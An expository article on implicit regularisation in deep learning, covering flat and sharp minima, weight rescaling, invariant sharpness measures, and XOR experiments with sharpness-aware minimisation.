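# What Training Selects: Flat Minima, Generalisation and the Structure of Learned Functions

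## What implicit regularisation is, and what the width of a minimum means

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well. A neural network is a function with many weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Large networks often have more weights than examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and the resulting functions can differ on any other input.

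Engineers can break such ties by adding a penalty, for example on large weights, to the quantity that training minimises. This is called explicit regularisation. Implicit regularisation has a similar effect without an added penalty. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) make this comparison precise by looking for the penalty that would have led to the same weights if someone had added it. For gradient descent that stops early, theory shows that this penalty is on the squared size of the weights. Rudoler and colleagues note that rigorous results of this kind mostly concern shallow or linear networks and idealised versions of gradient descent, which differ from what people use in practice.

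### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on it without changing any settings. A convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.78 per cent on test images, which is about chance. With the true labels, and with explicit regularisation off, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly and scored 85.75 per cent on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

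Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by how rich a set of functions the model can represent. One measure of richness is Rademacher complexity, which is how well that set can fit random labels. If a network can fit them all, its Rademacher complexity is near the maximum, and the bound then allows any test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the networks can't be limited to simple functions in practice, because they fit random labels during training and a simple class of functions could not have done so.

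Explicit regularisation does not fully explain why neural networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images together raised test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent when Zhang and colleagues removed all the regularisers, but that is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance.

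Some solutions fit the true labels but generalise badly. One way to make them is to add images with wrong labels to the training set. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, did this with CIFAR-10 and with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and obtained networks that fit the original examples but do poorly on new ones. Ordinary training does not reach such solutions, so something selects among the solutions that fit the training data.

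Researchers disagree about how strange this is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a polynomial of order 150 behaves the same way if its higher-order terms are penalised more heavily. It can fit pure noise, yet it fits simple data with a simple curve. Wilson argues that a model can be as flexible as we like if it also has a soft preference for simple solutions. In the polynomial, that preference comes from an explicit penalty, but we still have to explain where it comes from in a network trained without one.

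### Loss, minima and curvature

The loss measures how badly the network's outputs match the training labels. With two weights, one can picture it as the height of a landscape above a map, where each point on the map is one setting of the weights. The gradient gives the slope at a point, and an optimiser is a rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic optimiser, steps downhill using the slope computed on a small random batch of examples. A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits the training data exactly. Generalisation means low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Some authors use the word for the gap between training and test error, but for an interpolating solution that gap equals the test error, because the training error is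 zero.

At a minimum the slope is zero, so the second derivatives determine the shape of the loss nearby. The Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the basin, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Moving a distance r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr², so the loss rises by ε after a distance of about √(2ε/λ).

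Suppose the two eigenvalues are 100 and 1. The loss then rises by 0.5 after a move of 0.1 in the steep direction, and only after a move of 1 in the shallow one. If an eigenvalue is zero, the basin is a trough with a level floor. The width of a minimum, or its flatness, is how far the weights can move before the loss rises much. Sharpness is the curvature. (The number of units in a layer, which much of the literature calls network width, is a different matter.)

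The Hessian of the loss has one eigenvalue for each of the network's weights, so measuring sharpness with a single number means summarising them. The usual choices are the largest eigenvalue and the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. These can rank minima differently. A minimum with eigenvalues 100 and 1 is sharper than one with eigenvalues 60 and 60 if we use the largest eigenvalue, but flatter if we use the trace.

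### The least-norm solution

The simplest proven implicit bias appears in linear regression with more unknowns than equations. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and label 5. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

Let the loss be ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Its gradient is the prediction error times the input (1, 2), so every update moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent goes to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), halving the error each time, and converges to (1, 2). Every solution has the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1). Because (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, the squared length of a solution is 5 + 5s², which is smallest at s = 0. Gradient descent has therefore found the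 least-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data, even though the loss has no term that penalises length.

Zhang and colleagues show that the same argument works for n examples. Each update is a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a combination, and exactly one combination fits all the labels if the inputs are linearly independent. The solution depends on the starting point as well as the algorithm. The same updates lead to (3, 1) if the weights start at (2, −1).

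The choice among solutions affects predictions on new inputs. For the input (2, −1), the solution (1, 2) predicts 0, (3, 1) predicts 5 and (5, 0) predicts 10. Which prediction is best depends on the true relation, which the one training example does not determine.

Width plays no part here. The Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) at every point, with eigenvalues 5 and 0, so all the solutions are equally sharp. In linear models generally, all minima have the same curvature, but there is still an implicit bias.

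Only experiments can show whether the least-norm bias helps. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues computed the least-norm solution of a kernel model, which is linear regression on transformed inputs, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. When they first preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error halved to 0.6 per cent, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. They conclude that the norm does not predict generalisation. However, they compared two representations of the images, so their result does not show whether the least-norm solution is a good choice within either one.

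### The flat-minima account

In a deep network the Hessian varies from one minimum to another, so width can in principle distinguish them. The flat-minima account of generalisation depends on this variation. It combines the claims that training tends to reach wide minima and that wide minima generalise well. Fan and colleagues stress that these are separate assumptions; either could be true without the other.

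The argument that wide minima generalise goes back to the 1990s. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber based it on description length in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper that preceded their longer article *Flat Minima* (1997). They considered the largest box around a minimum within which the error stays below some tolerance. If the box is wide along a given weight, that weight can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits; a side ten times as long saves about 3.3 bits. A wide minimum thus corresponds to a network with a short description. By the principle of minimum description length, short descriptions that fit the data tend to fit new data too.

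Wilson gives a modern bound that makes the last step exact. Suppose that a code fixed before anyone sees the data describes the learned function in C bits, and that there are n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error exceeds the training error by at most √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a description of 10,000 bits limits the excess to about 26 percentage points, and one of 1,000 bits to about 8. This does not imply that sharp minima generalise badly, because width is only one property that allows a short description, and a narrow minimum may also have one, for instance because its exact weights follow a simple pattern.

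Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed a new algorithm that looks for wide minima by minimising the training error plus a term for the number of bits. They did not hold that ordinary training, the baseline their algorithm beat, finds such minima. In one experiment, they trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points. The error rates of the ordinary networks were 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the lowest possible rate, while those of the networks trained with the new algorithm were at most 0.25 points above it. The new algorithm had also shut down all but one of the hidden units, so the result does not separate the benefit of width from that of a smaller network.

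*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gave the claim about ordinary training its best-known support two decades later. Practitioners had noticed that networks generalise less well when each update uses a large batch of examples. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, a common variant of SGD, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They ran each setup from five starting points until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. If the box is small enough, this measure reflects the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

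| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
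| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Training accuracy was above 98 per cent throughout. In all six cases the large batch led to a sharper solution and a lower test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues attribute this to the noise in a slope estimated from a few examples, which pushes the weights out of narrow basins until they settle in one too wide to leave. A large batch gives a more accurate estimate, with too little noise for the weights to escape a narrow basin.

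The experiment shows clearly that batch size affects sharpness, but it is weaker evidence that sharpness causes the loss of accuracy. A larger rise in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by 0.22 points, while the shallow network on CIFAR-100 lost over three points with a ninefold rise in sharpness (though comparisons across datasets are rough). Keskar and colleagues also tried remedies such as data augmentation and adversarial training, which narrowed the accuracy gap even though the solutions stayed relatively sharp.

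The gap proved easier to close than it had looked. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) addressed it within a year. A later survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes work that traced the gap to the smaller number of updates in large-batch training and eliminated it by adjusting that number. The survey also cites ImageNet runs that used batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, after changes to the learning-rate schedule. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, also from 2017, raised an objection in principle, arguing that one can rescale a network's weights in a way that changes its sharpness but not its function.

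### Three views of what implicit bias is for

Most researchers have held that implicit bias explains generalisation. *Deep learning* (2021), a review by statisticians, takes as a working hypothesis that the training algorithm determines which of the models that interpolate the data is chosen. Recent evidence supports this view. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained with batches of 32 and of 2,048 all fitted the training set perfectly, yet differed by 2.25 percentage points in test accuracy. Yu (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with quasi-Newton training, which uses estimates of curvature to choose its steps. When allowed to fit the training data without restriction, the quasi-Newton method reached deeper minima that SGD never found, and these generalised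 less well.

Effects of a few percentage points are real, but they are small compared with the gap between 85 per cent accuracy and chance. A rival view is therefore that generalisation comes mostly from architecture and data, and that the optimiser is secondary. Wilson holds that the biases of stochastic training are unnecessary for generalisation, because the weight settings that fit the data and generalise vastly outnumber those that fit and do not (a claim known as the volume hypothesis). Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a related result about a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. If a much smaller network could have produced the labels, this learner generalises, at a rate that depends partly on the smaller network's size. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the advantage of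 gradient training over random choice generally shrinks as the amount of data grows.

The two positions can be partly reconciled by separating the roles of the architecture and the optimiser. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimiser selects one of them. The separation is not complete, because in Madhow and Wang's proof the architecture also determines how much of weight space each function occupies, and so influences which one is selected.

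A third group thinks the optimiser matters chiefly for properties of the solution other than test error, such as the features it relies on or how well it keeps old skills while learning new ones. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) make the general case in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue along the same lines about language models in *Position*. Language models often reach a low loss on test data as well as training data, and many different models share that low test loss. Test loss alone therefore can't show which of them training will produce, or how that model will behave on unusual inputs.

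### Three separate questions

Disputes about flat minima often run together questions that need different evidence.

The choice of training method can change the width of the minimum, as Keskar and colleagues showed for batch size. The effect may depend on how width is measured. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compared networks trained on three-dimensional shapes with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser. Curvature at the solution was larger for Muon, but the loss in the surrounding region looked smoother.

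Whether width predicts test error seems to depend on what causes the difference in width. Fan and colleagues found that wider minima went with higher test accuracy when they varied the batch size, but that the relation reversed when they varied the amount of training data. Networks trained on far more data generalised much better than networks trained only on a small set, yet their minima were narrower when measured on the loss of that small set.

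*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, where the data carry little signal, the optimiser determines which of many nearly optimal functions training produces, even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable. Two networks may also compute the same function with different weights. No test of their outputs can distinguish them, but Reizinger and colleagues point out that their functions can diverge after further training.

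## Rescaling the weights: one function with many sharpness values

Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, and so have the same test error, but they can differ in sharpness, which depends on the weights themselves. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues based the best-known objection to the flat-minima account on this observation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.

Their argument uses a property of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive constant α multiplies its output by α. So multiplying all the weights in one layer by α and dividing those in the next layer by α leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, but it changes the Hessian. If α is greater than 1, a weight in the layer with the enlarged weights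 must now move α times as far to have the same effect, so the curvature there falls by a factor of α². In the next layer, the curvature rises by the same factor.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has one weight w in its first layer and one weight a in its second, and predicts a·w·x. (A ReLU between the layers would change nothing as long as w and x are positive.) The only training example has x = 1 and y = 1, and the loss is ½(aw − 1)². The loss is zero wherever aw = 1, so the minima form a curve that includes the points (a, w) = (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). Every point on the curve gives the same function, which returns its input.

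At any minimum, the Hessian has rows (w², 1) and (1, a²). Its determinant is a²w² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. This eigenvalue corresponds to moving along the curve of minima, where the loss is constant. The other eigenvalue is the largest and equals the trace, a² + w², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

Raising w by 0.1 from (1, 1) changes the prediction for the training example from 1 to 1.1, and the loss rises to 0.005. The same change from (10, 0.1) raises the prediction to 2 and the loss to 0.5, which is a hundred times as much. Before this change, the two networks have the same test error on any data.

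Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be rescaled to make the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, and so the trace, arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian is not zero. In a deeper network whose Hessian has rank r and whose smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen level. Rescaling can therefore still inflate a sharpness measure that ignores a few steep directions.

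Other definitions of width have related problems. Keskar and colleagues searched a neighbourhood of the minimum for the highest loss. If the first layer is shrunk enough, that neighbourhood includes a network whose first layer is zero and whose output is therefore constant, so their measure is at least the value given by the loss of the best constant prediction. (A neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around (10, 0.1), for example, includes (10, 0).) Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for the version of this measure that searches only a random subspace. Another definition of width is the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, but this is infinite for every minimum and so cannot be used to rank them.

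### What the objection proves

Rescaling can bring two interpolating solutions to the same sharpness, if we choose a high enough value, even when one generalises well and the other badly. Raw sharpness therefore cannot by itself determine generalisation or any other property of the function, such as how smooth it is or which inputs it relies on.

Despite this objection, sharpness may still correlate with generalisation among the networks that training produces, because training reaches some rescalings more often than others. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − w² constant. A run that starts from (0.1, 0.1) therefore ends at (1, 1), and only a run that starts with very unequal weights ends at (10, 0.1). Keskar and colleagues' observation about batch size still stands, but any explanation of it must include how training sets the scale of each layer.

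The objection also does not show that penalising sharpness during training is useless. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, separate these two roles using weight decay. Weight decay often improves test performance, even though rescaling can change the size of the weights without changing the function. In the two-weight example, the squared size of the weights is a² + w², the same as the sharpness, so weight decay also pulls the network towards its least sharp form.

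### The flattest implementation

Rescaling can increase sharpness without limit, but it can reduce it only so far. In the example, the sharpness is a² + w², which equals (a − w)² + 2aw. Since aw = 1 at every minimum, the sharpness there is (a − w)² + 2, so its lowest value is 2, reached when a = w. We can call the least sharp setting of the weights with which a given network can compute a given function the function's flattest implementation in that network.

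The lower limit can differ from one function to another, so it might carry information about the function that raw sharpness does not. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, calculated the least Hessian trace that rescaling can reach in a network with one hidden layer. For ReLU units and d normally distributed inputs, it is roughly √d times the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights, measured after each hidden unit is rescaled so that its incoming weights form a vector of length 1. A network that needs large outgoing weights, measured this way, to fit the data is therefore sharp under every rescaling.

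Vardhan and colleagues used this to compare good and bad interpolating solutions when the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. They describe a class of bad solutions whose hidden units are nearly perpendicular to those directions. With ReLU units and n training examples, the smallest trace these solutions can have is at least about √n times a lower limit that applies to all interpolating solutions. Rescaling can make good solutions arbitrarily sharp, but it cannot make these bad ones as flat as the flattest interpolating solutions. Under further conditions, including very little label noise, they prove that the flattest interpolating solutions generalise. The lower limit also affects which solutions training can reach, because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size.

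Even the least sharpness reachable by rescaling may exceed that of the flattest weights that compute the same function. Suppose the network has two pairs of weights and predicts (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x. If the first product is 2 and the second is −1, the network fits the example and again returns its input. Rescaling each pair separately cannot bring the trace below 2·2 + 2·1 = 6. Setting a₁ and w₁ to 1 and the second pair to zero gives the same function with a trace of 2.

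The lower limit also depends on how the weights are written. Weight normalisation, a common technique, writes a weight vector as a length s times a direction v/‖v‖. The length of v then has no effect on the function, but Dinh and colleagues point out that changing it can make the curvature with respect to v as small or as large as one likes. A flattest implementation therefore makes sense only for a stated way of writing the weights.

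### Measures that rescaling cannot change

Another reply is to define sharpness so that rescaling a network does not change it. This removes the objection but does not by itself connect sharpness with test error. The training loss is also unaffected by rescaling, yet it is zero for all interpolating solutions, whether they generalise well or badly. Each measure therefore needs a separate argument for its link to generalisation.

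Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed adaptive sharpness in *ASAM*. It is the largest rise in loss within a region whose extent along each weight is proportional to the size of that weight. In the two-weight example, changing a by a fraction s and w by a fraction t multiplies the prediction by (1 + s)(1 + t), whatever a and w are, so every minimum has the same adaptive sharpness. They proved that any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged also leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged. In practice they added a small constant to the size of each weight for stability, which makes the invariance approximate.

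They also give an upper bound on test loss, which is the sum of the highest training loss within the region and a term that grows with the squared size of the weights. Rescaling changes only the second term, which in the example again depends on a² + w². The bound is therefore tightest for the flattest implementation, and it still contains the quantity that adaptive sharpness was meant to remove.

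Relative flatness has a more explicit link to test error. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) multiply the curvature in one layer by the squared size of its weights. Despite the name, lower values mean flatter minima. For the weight w in the example, the measure is w² · a² = 1 at every minimum. For a full weight matrix, they multiply the inner product of each pair of rows by the trace of the matching block of the Hessian, then add up the results. Rescaling whole layers does not change the sum, but rescaling single units can, unless one first standardises the features that enter the layer.

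The link exists because a layer multiplies its weights by its input features, so changing the weights by a small proportion has the same effect on the output as changing the features by that proportion. If the loss barely rises when the weights change slightly, it also barely rises when the features of a training example change slightly, as long as the correct label stays the same. Low relative flatness therefore implies a small gap between training and test loss, provided that new examples have features close to those of training examples and that labels are constant in the neighbourhood of each training example.

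Petzka and colleagues tested the second condition on artificial data by moving the classes closer together, with 100 datasets of 500 points at each distance. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap weakened and eventually disappeared as labels became less constant around the training points. The measure was invariant throughout, so invariance cannot have produced the correlation.

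### Measures based on Fisher information

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher matrix and H the Hessian. This measures curvature relative to how much the predictions change rather than how far the weights move. A change of coordinates with Jacobian J turns H at a minimum into J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and G into J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹, so J cancels in the trace and the sharpness stays the same.

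Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, had already shown that this cancellation works for any rule for measuring distances between weights, not only the Fisher matrix, if one converts the rule along with the weights. In the same way, a room keeps its size when we switch from metres to feet. But this result covers only new descriptions of the same point. Rescaling moves the network to a different point, from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), and the curvature measured with ordinary Euclidean distance still differs between the two. The Fisher matrix can also handle rescaling because it is computed from the network's predictions, which rescaling does not change.

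Computing G⁻¹H requires G to have an inverse, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix has none in overparametrised networks. In the two-weight example, if we treat the prediction as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, G has rows (w², 1) and (1, a²) at a minimum. This matrix equals the Hessian, and its determinant is zero, so it has no inverse. If we leave out the flat direction, the trace of G⁻¹H is 1 at every minimum.

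The same is true beyond this example. With squared loss, G computed on the training inputs equals H at every interpolating solution, so the trace only counts the directions in which the training predictions can change. For a large network with one output, this count is typically the number of training examples. The trace is invariant, but it can't distinguish a solution that generalises from one that does not.

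A different measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, avoids the inverse by using the Fisher matrix to measure the length of the weight vector itself. The table gives the values for the two settings of the weights.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace, or largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest rise in loss within distance 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive sharpness, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
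| Relative flatness of the first layer | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 2 | 2 |
| Trace of G⁻¹H | undefined | undefined |

In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues used only the diagonal of G and added a small constant to it. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate is not exactly invariant. When they varied the batch size of SGD, the estimate was always about 430 to 500 times the raw Hessian trace, so both measures ranked the networks in the same order. On CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the estimate by three quarters, but accuracy fell from 80.7 to 60.9 per cent. They attribute this to a failure to converge.

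Ahmed and colleagues' theory does not fill the gap. Their bound on test loss, as printed, has sharpness in the denominator, so it tightens as sharpness grows, contrary to their description of it. They also argue that SGD favours minima with low Fisher-based sharpness, but they concede that the probability they derive for each basin depends only on the raw Hessian.

### Beyond rescaling

Rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. Cheng and colleagues make this point about invariant measures in general, and the network with two cancelling pairs is a simple example. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that transformers, the networks behind most language models, allow still more such changes. Their attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so one can multiply the first by any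 invertible matrix and cancel the change in the second. This can alter adaptive sharpness.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all weight settings connected by a chosen family of such changes as a single point, and measures the trace of the Hessian in the space of these points. For interpolating solutions under squared loss, a low trace limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs. This limits the test error if new inputs lie close enough to training inputs and certain quantities stay bounded around them.

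Under these assumptions, Miyagawa proves a link to generalisation through the smoothness of the function. The value of the trace still depends on how one chooses to measure distance in the new space, and the constants in the bound depend on the size of the first layer in a chosen representative of each point. The bound also works in only one direction, so a sharp solution may still generalise well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that networks trained with regularisation were often sharper, as measured by the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, than those trained without it, yet generalised better.

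## The XOR task: when the flattest solution generalises

Rescaling can make any good solution sharp, so a theory that links flatness to generalisation can claim that sufficiently flat solutions generalise, but not that sharp ones fail to. The claim about flat solutions is most plausible for the flattest ones, those with the lowest Hessian trace among all weight settings that fit the training data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested it in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using a task simple enough that they could calculate the lowest trace exactly in several cases.

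The inputs in this task are vectors of d numbers, each randomly +1 or −1. The label is the product of the first two numbers, so it is +1 if their signs agree and −1 if they differ. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. The other d − 2 numbers do not affect the label.

Wen and colleagues proved results about the flattest solutions for two-layer ReLU networks, then trained such networks with 500 hidden units on 100 examples with d = 30. To reach flat solutions, they used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Earlier theory had shown that SAM favours interpolating solutions with a low Hessian trace if it uses one example at a time and takes small steps.

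The outcome depended on details of the architecture. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted input, and normalisation rescales the outputs of the hidden units.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does training with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias in the first layer | No | No |
| Bias and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
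| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

### Why the flattest solutions generalise without a bias

A hidden unit with incoming weights w and no bias is active (has a positive output) when w·x is positive. If it is active on x, it is inactive on −x, and both inputs are equally likely. With somewhat more than d log d training examples, every possible unit is therefore active on a sizeable share of them, and its average squared output is proportional to the squared length of w.

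Wen and colleagues show that the Hessian trace of an interpolating solution, which measures its sharpness, is within a constant factor of the squared size of the incoming weights plus d times the squared size of the outgoing weights. The flattest solutions therefore have small weights. Networks with weights this small form a class with low Rademacher complexity, so the test error of every flattest solution is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. By comparison, a kernel model that approximates a very large network needs on the order of d² examples for this task.

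In the experiment, SAM and ordinary gradient descent with weight decay both reached flat solutions that generalised perfectly. The trace also fell during training with weight decay, as expected if sharpness follows the size of the weights.

### How a bias allows memorising at minimal sharpness

With a bias, sharpness is no longer linked to the size of the weights. For an interpolating solution under squared loss, the Hessian trace is twice the squared length of the network's output gradient, averaged over the training examples. A hidden unit with positive output h on an example and outgoing weight a adds h² to that example's squared gradient length through its outgoing weight, and a²(d + 1) through its incoming weights and bias.

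The sum h² + a²(d + 1) is at least 2√(d + 1)·|ah|. On each example, the products ah of the active units must add up to the label, which is 1 or −1. The squared length is therefore at least 2√(d + 1), and the trace is at least 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30. A solution reaches this limit if, on every example, each active unit has h = √(d + 1)·|a| and each product ah has the same sign as the label.

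A network can meet these conditions with a separate hidden unit for each training example. The unit's incoming weights equal the example, and its bias is −29. On that example the unit's total input is 30 − 29 = 1. Any other vector of thirty signs differs in at least one place, which lowers the total by 2 or more, so the unit's output is zero. The next step is to multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 2.36, the fourth root of 31, and set the outgoing weight to 1/2.36 or −1/2.36, depending on the label. The network then fits every training example, and its trace is 22.3, the lowest possible.

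This network has memorised the training set. It returns zero on all but 100 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs. Its incoming weights and biases are large, but the trace depends on them only through the units' outputs on the training examples, where the bias cancels most of the weighted input. Without the bias, each unit would be active on about half of all inputs.

Another network, with four active hidden units, has learned the task perfectly. The inputs to these units are x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ − x₂ − 1, −x₁ + x₂ − 1 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1. For any input to the network, exactly one of these is positive, and it equals 1. With the same scaling as before, and a positive outgoing weight for the two units that detect equal signs, the network returns x₁x₂ for every input. Its trace is also 22.3, so the trace cannot distinguish it from the network that fails on every new input.

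When Wen and colleagues trained the network with a bias, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but it generalised much worse. Its performance on new inputs began to decline after 4,000 passes through the data. They saw similar failures with three layers, with a smooth activation function in place of the ReLU, and with a logistic loss.

### The same sharpness, a different outcome

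The network with batch normalisation also has a bias, so a bias alone does not determine whether the flattest solution generalises. Wen and colleagues use a simplified version of batch normalisation, which divides each hidden unit's output by its root-mean-square over the training set and multiplies it by a learned factor γ. This makes solutions that memorise the training examples sharper. A unit that is active on one example in 100 has a normalised output of 10γ on that example, while one that is active on a quarter of the examples has an output of about 2γ.

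The lowest trace that either solution can approach is proportional to the sum of |γa| over its hidden units, where a is the unit's outgoing weight. The memorising network needs 100 units with |γa| = 1/10, for a total of 10. The four-unit network needs |γa| = 1/2 in each unit, for a total of 2, so it can be five times as flat.

Wen and colleagues prove that every nearly flattest solution of this network generalises if each setting of the irrelevant coordinates in the training set appears with all four sign patterns of the first two coordinates, and if those settings vary enough. SAM also succeeded on a random training set. The largest hidden unit it found had weights of 18.581 and −18.582 on the first two coordinates, while the vector of its weights on the other 28 had a length of only 0.02.

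Layer normalisation divides the vector of hidden outputs by its length, separately for each input. In the simplified version, the lowest possible trace for the XOR task is 2. A solution reaches it if one hidden unit is active on each training example, and both the memorising network and the four-unit network meet this condition. In theory, the two are therefore equally flat, as they were with a bias and no normalisation, but this time SAM generalised almost perfectly.

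Under normalisation, larger weights in the first layer reduce the curvature without changing the function, so SAM could have lowered the trace merely by enlarging those weights. To test this, Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first layer's weights and biases at 10, and the network still generalised almost perfectly.

Minimal sharpness can't explain this success, because a network that fails on every new input is just as flat. It also can't explain the failure without normalisation, where a perfect solution was also available. In both cases something else about training must favour one flat solution over another, as the starting point and the direction of the updates do in linear regression. Wen and colleagues do not identify this mechanism in their networks.

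### Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on a few directions

Vardhan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about flatness in 2026. Their inputs are normally distributed, and their labels depend on a few directions, as XOR labels depend on two. The number of training examples equals the number of dimensions (n = d), and the labels may be noisy. The networks have no bias terms and at least as many hidden units as training examples. Their activation function raises the absolute value of its input to a power c, then multiplies the result by one constant for positive inputs and another for negative inputs; c is 1 for the ReLU and 2 for squaring.

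Their result on bad solutions, described earlier for ReLU networks, also holds for other powers. Rescaling such a solution cannot bring its trace below about n^(c/(c+1)) times the minimum. With 500 examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this factor is 22 for the ReLU and 63 for squaring.

The reason is the length of the outgoing weight vector, a. If we fix the hidden units and collect their outputs in a matrix U, with one row for each of the n training examples, then a must solve Ua = y, where y contains the labels. The hidden outputs have a non-zero average, so U stretches one direction by about √(mn), where m is the number of hidden units, and the others by only about √m. If the hidden units barely depend on the relevant directions, the labels vary almost independently of the hidden outputs. Fitting this variation relies on the directions that U stretches less, so a must be about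 √n times as long as the minimum.

The class of bad solutions is narrow, however. It contains only networks in which every combination of the hidden weight vectors is nearly perpendicular to the relevant directions. A network with at least d randomly oriented hidden units is not in this class, because its weight vectors span the whole input space.

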